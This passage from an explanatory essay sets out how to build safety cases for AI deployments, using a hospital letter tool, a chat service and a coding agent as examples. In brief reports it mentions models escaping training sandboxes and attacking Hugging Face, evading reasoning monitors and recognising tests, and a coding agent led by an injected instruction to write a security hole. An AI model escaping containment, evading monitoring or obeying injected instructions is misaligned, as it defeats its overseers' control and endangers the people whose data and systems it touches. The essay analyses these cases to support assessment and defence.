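Another possible explanation is that the feature simply responds to a number beside the name of a medicine. Most drafts can't be used to test this, because most patients take the usual dose, so a dose copied from the record is identical to one supplied from habit. The developer can test it using fresh drafts for patients with unusual doses. Fresh drafts also help rule out coincidence, because a search through 32,768 unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 1,600 apparent matches by chance.

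The finding passes one of the five tests, which is a reason to extend the study to scanned notes but not yet to change the hospital's decision.

The answers the firm needs depend on how it will use the finding. If it only wanted ideas about which drafts to test next, a weak finding would do no harm, since the tests would soon show whether it was useful. But if the firm intends to test less or allow more uses because of the finding, it needs good answers to all five questions.

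### Combining evidence in a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use it to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That paper's definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on those models, so the makers of the letter tool could not simply rely on the model developer's case.

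The hospital's case might start with the claim that at most 1 letter in 5,000 goes out with a wrong dose. This would follow from two narrower claims, that at most 1 draft in 1,000 is wrong and that doctors catch at least 80% of the wrong ones. Tests on 3,000 drafts for each type of note support the first. The hospital can support the second by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many the doctors correct. If each narrower claim has 95% confidence, the hospital can have at least 90% confidence that both are true.

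Other evidence supports the assumptions behind these figures: the tests with edited records, the pharmacist's checks on signed letters, and the rule that keeps out letters from outside the hospital.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system's condition into four states: working correctly, in error, failed safely and failed unsafely. A wrong dose in a draft letter is an error. If the doctor corrects it, the system returns to working order, which they call fault tolerance. If the letter goes out uncorrected but the patient's pharmacist notices and telephones the hospital, the failure may still be safe. Better training of the model makes errors less common, while the doctor and the pharmacist prevent errors from doing harm. A safety case that contains only evidence about the model therefore gives no reason to expect that an error will be caught before it does harm.

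Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. Many of the worst accidents they list came from unexpected interactions between parts that each worked as specified. They cite an analysis of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs, in which researchers found previously unrecognised hazards by including the people and organisations around the software. In the hospital, a doctor who trusts the dose check may stop reading the doses, even if the check and the doctor each looked reliable when the hospital tested them separately.

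### Layers that share a weakness

The hospital multiplied 1 in 1,000 by the 20% of errors that doctors miss. This is valid only if doctors miss 20% of the errors that this particular tool makes. If the tool tends to write the usual dose in place of the patient's own, its errors are the ones that look most normal to a doctor. Suppose doctors catch 90% of randomly altered doses but only 40% of these substitutions. If all of the tool's errors are substitutions, about 1 letter in 1,700 goes out with the wrong dose, three times the hospital's limit. Planting random errors in the practice drafts would have hidden this problem, because doctors would have caught most of them.

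The same difficulty affects automatic safeguards. Suppose the public chat has three filters against harmful requests, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 1 attack in 1,000 passes all three. But suppose also that 5% of attacks are in a language that none of the filters learned, and that these always get through. In general, if $k$ filters each miss a share $m$ of attacks, and a share $w$ exploits a weakness they all have, the share that passes every filter is

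$$w+(1-w)\left(\frac{m-w}{1-w}\right)^k,$$

provided that the remaining misses are independent. With $m$ at 10% and $w$ at 5%, two filters let through 5.3% of attacks and three let through 5.0%, which is 50 times the figure for independent filters. Further filters of the same kind can't bring it below 5%. And $w$ is the share of attacks at present. Once attackers discover the weakness, it could approach 100%.

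It is easy to build in shared weaknesses by accident. An operator may train a probe on labels that a language model wrote, then use the same model to review the probe's alarms, so both are likely to make the same mistakes. In the letter tool, the model and the dose check may both read the text that the scanning software produced, so neither will detect the error if the software turned 2.5 mg into 25 mg. Different kinds of evidence can also become less reliable at the same time. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

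Layered safeguards add the most protection when they fail for unrelated reasons. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a network configuration error to reach the live internet. The error defeated the containment but did not affect OpenAI's monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

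To measure how well layered filters work together, a tester has to send the same attacks through all of them and count the attacks that pass every filter. If none of about 3,000 attacks gets through, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 would. Roughly estimating each filter's own miss rate takes only a few hundred attacks, so a tester could use fewer attacks by measuring the filters separately and multiplying their miss rates. An assessor should reject that calculation unless someone has tested its assumption that the filters miss attacks independently of one another.

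### What OpenAI proposed for training

Safety cases usually concern a finished product, but a model can do damage before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the attack, because it happened much earlier in development.

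On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because the new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

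The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* sets out the guidelines under three headings:

- Alignment training. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, clean the training data with both AI agents and manual review, and track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions.
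- Containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) using versions of the model from the run itself. They should also attack every service the model could reach.
- Monitoring. A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter.

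These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would help the hospital decide about the letter tool only by giving it some confidence in how the developer trained the model. But they directly address some shared weaknesses. For example, the thresholds for a model recognising that it is being tested protect the value of all later behavioural evidence.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. The model's alignment and the controls in the surrounding system become more important as the model gains access to more of the outside world.

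Interpretability contributes mainly to the monitoring. Business Today describes probes on the model's activations as the first layer, then models that review its reasoning and tool use, then agents that can examine a complete transcript. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an attack it already knew about. One replay can't show how often the system would miss a different attack, or what the probes contributed to the result.

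OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to check part of this work. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests and will have access to safety case documents, while Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is an important gap because a safety case depends on the company following the procedures it describes.

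### How much weight interpretability should carry

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about how much a decision should depend on knowledge of a model's internals. The most demanding view is that nobody should deploy a very capable system without that knowledge. If a model deliberately appears safe, evidence from its internals may be the only kind that could expose the deception, and filters and permissions stop only the harms that someone thought to specify.

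A requirement doesn't create a method for meeting it. Barez and colleagues, who share the concern, say it is unclear whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss. Under commercial pressure, companies might meet the requirement with weak findings, which would be worse than admitting that nobody knows. Strict enforcement would in effect ban the systems it covers for now. That may be justified when a failure would be irreversible, but supporters should defend it as a ban.

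OpenAI has since proposed a similar requirement. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that these limits could change as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer could try to meet this condition with probes or with records of the model's actions and reasoning, so it requires less knowledge of the model's internals than the view above.

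Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach to interpretability research from an ambitious one. Pragmatic researchers choose a task with a measurable result and keep the tools that improve it. This approach has already produced misuse probes that need little compute and helped Anthropic's researchers find faulty training data, without fully explaining any model. It also includes a comparison with simpler methods, which protects assessors from impressive but useless explanations. Its weakness is that researchers can measure success only on problems whose answers they know. The tools that found planted behaviours did not help predict ordinary ones, and even a long record of successful detections would not justify claiming that nothing else is wrong.

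Ambitious researchers aim for a complete account of the mechanisms, because a claim of absence would need something close to that, comparable to what aircraft engineers know about their designs. If understanding accumulates as Cammarata expects, slow early progress is a poor guide to the eventual result. But this is mainly an argument about what research to fund. A hospital that has to decide this month can consider full understanding a worthwhile goal and still give it no weight in the decision, because nobody can supply it yet. Barez and colleagues list two risks of mechanistic interpretability: it can take money and researchers away from other work, and partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

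Sceptics think the whole effort is unlikely to succeed. They argue that a complex system's behaviour can depend on very many small interactions, with no short description that preserves what matters. An account simple enough for a person to follow would then leave out the cases an assessor most needs to know about. The very low coverage of existing circuit studies fits this view, as do past accidents in which every component worked as intended.

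This is a serious objection to claims of completeness, but a much weaker one to modest claims. A doctor can use a blood test without a complete theory of the body, as long as someone has measured how often the test is right. Similarly, a probe with measured error rates is useful even if no one ever explains the rest of the model.

Another response is to avoid opaque models wherever the stakes are high. Ward notes that a model may be its own explanation if it is transparent and easily understood. Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will need to return within a month. A score that adds points for age, previous admissions and a few test results can fit on one page. That page contains the entire calculation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful. If the score is about as accurate as a neural network, the network has no advantage that would justify the extra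 uncertainty.

Nobody knows how to write a discharge letter with a points-based score that fits on a page, so the argument has limited force for general-purpose systems. But designers can often separate the critical step from the rest. The hospital could have an ordinary program copy the medicines and doses from the record into a table, and let the model write only the surrounding text. The model then couldn't put a wrong dose in the table, though its text could still contradict the table.

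Bloomfield and Rushby go further. They describe a spectrum of safety cases, based on how much each relies on its AI components behaving well. At one end, the case doesn't rely on this at all and depends on simpler guards instead. A guard may also use AI, in which case a simpler guard checks it, and so on until the last guard is conventional software that engineers can fully test and inspect. The whole system can then be highly reliable with only weak assumptions about the model. The file permissions around the coding agent work this way.

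Guards need a clear definition of an error, and many also need AI to perceive the situation, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. The hospital's dose check is simple for typed notes, but for scanned notes it depends on image-reading software. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is the best choice wherever a guard can recognise the error, but it doesn't settle what to do in other cases.

An assessor can reach a decision without settling this debate by removing the interpretability findings from the safety case and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the findings only add support, and moderate evidence for them is enough. Otherwise, they have to meet the whole checklist, and few findings will at present.

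### Four outcomes for three products

Each group of uses can be accepted, accepted with monitoring, restricted or refused. Acceptance without special monitoring suits uses where failures do little harm and users can easily report them. Monitoring suits uses that have met their requirement but whose conditions may change. Restriction makes sense when the evidence covers only some of the uses and the operator can prevent the others. Refusal is necessary when the evidence doesn't show that the risk is within its limit and no enforceable restriction would bring it there.

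The table applies these outcomes to the three products, using invented results.

| Use | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat: limericks and birthday cards | Few complaints, little harm | Accept |
| Public chat: dose questions in 9 languages | 34,000 judged replies in each, no failures | Accept with monitoring |
| Public chat: dose questions in 3 other languages | 3,000 judged replies in each, no failures; circuits overlap with English | Restrict to quoting the published leaflet |
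| Hospital letters: typed notes | 3,000 drafts after the dose check, no failures | Accept with monitoring |
| Hospital letters: scanned notes | 2 wrong drafts in 3,000 | Restrict the tool to typed notes |
| Coding agent: changes to a copy of the code | None outside the assigned folder in 200 hours of attacks; one security hole inside it after 30 hours | Restrict: a person reviews each change before it goes live |
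| Coding agent: unattended changes to live systems | The same | Refuse |

The chat service's limit is 1 failure in 10,000 replies in each language. Showing that a language meets this limit takes 34,000 replies instead of 30,000, because reviewers caught only 90% of the bad replies that the operator planted to test them. In the other three languages, 3,000 replies support a limit of about 1 in 900. Accepting these languages too and relying on monitoring could expose many users to dangerous answers before reviewers found a problem. Suppose people ask 20,000 dose questions a day in one of them, and the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 replies a day would need about three days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and by then about 60 people would have received a dangerous answer. Monitoring can warn that accepted evidence no longer applies, but it is a poor substitute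 for gathering enough evidence before accepting a language.

The overlap between circuits does not replace the missing tests. The restriction also needs its own test because the service has to recognise a dose question before it can switch to the leaflet.

For typed notes, the hospital also edited 300 test records to give patients unusual doses. The model wrote the usual dose instead in three drafts, and the dose check stopped all three. The hospital can therefore accept this use even though it knows that the model sometimes defaults to the usual dose. Its case relies on the dose check, not on the model's reasons. The pharmacist's sample will show over time whether the check and the doctors are still catching errors.

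With two failures in 3,000 drafts from scanned notes, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which is above the limit of 1 in 1,000. The system would have passed with two failures in 6,300 drafts. The hospital should find the cause of the failures, repair it, and run a new test whose size it has fixed in advance. It shouldn't keep testing until the figures look better, because a tester who can stop whenever the results are favourable will pass too many bad systems.

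The coding agent's file permissions held for 200 hours, so the company can rely on them. Inside the folder it was permitted to use, however, a hostile instruction hidden in a file led the agent to write a security hole. Suppose the developer offers a probe that flags 80% of such attacks. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times still has an 89% chance of getting at least one past the probe. If the agent works on a copy of the code, a reviewer has time to find what the probe missed. On live systems with customers' data, the first successful attack may do damage that nobody can reverse, even if an alarm sounds a minute later. The company should not let the agent work on live systems until it can block such changes before they take effect.
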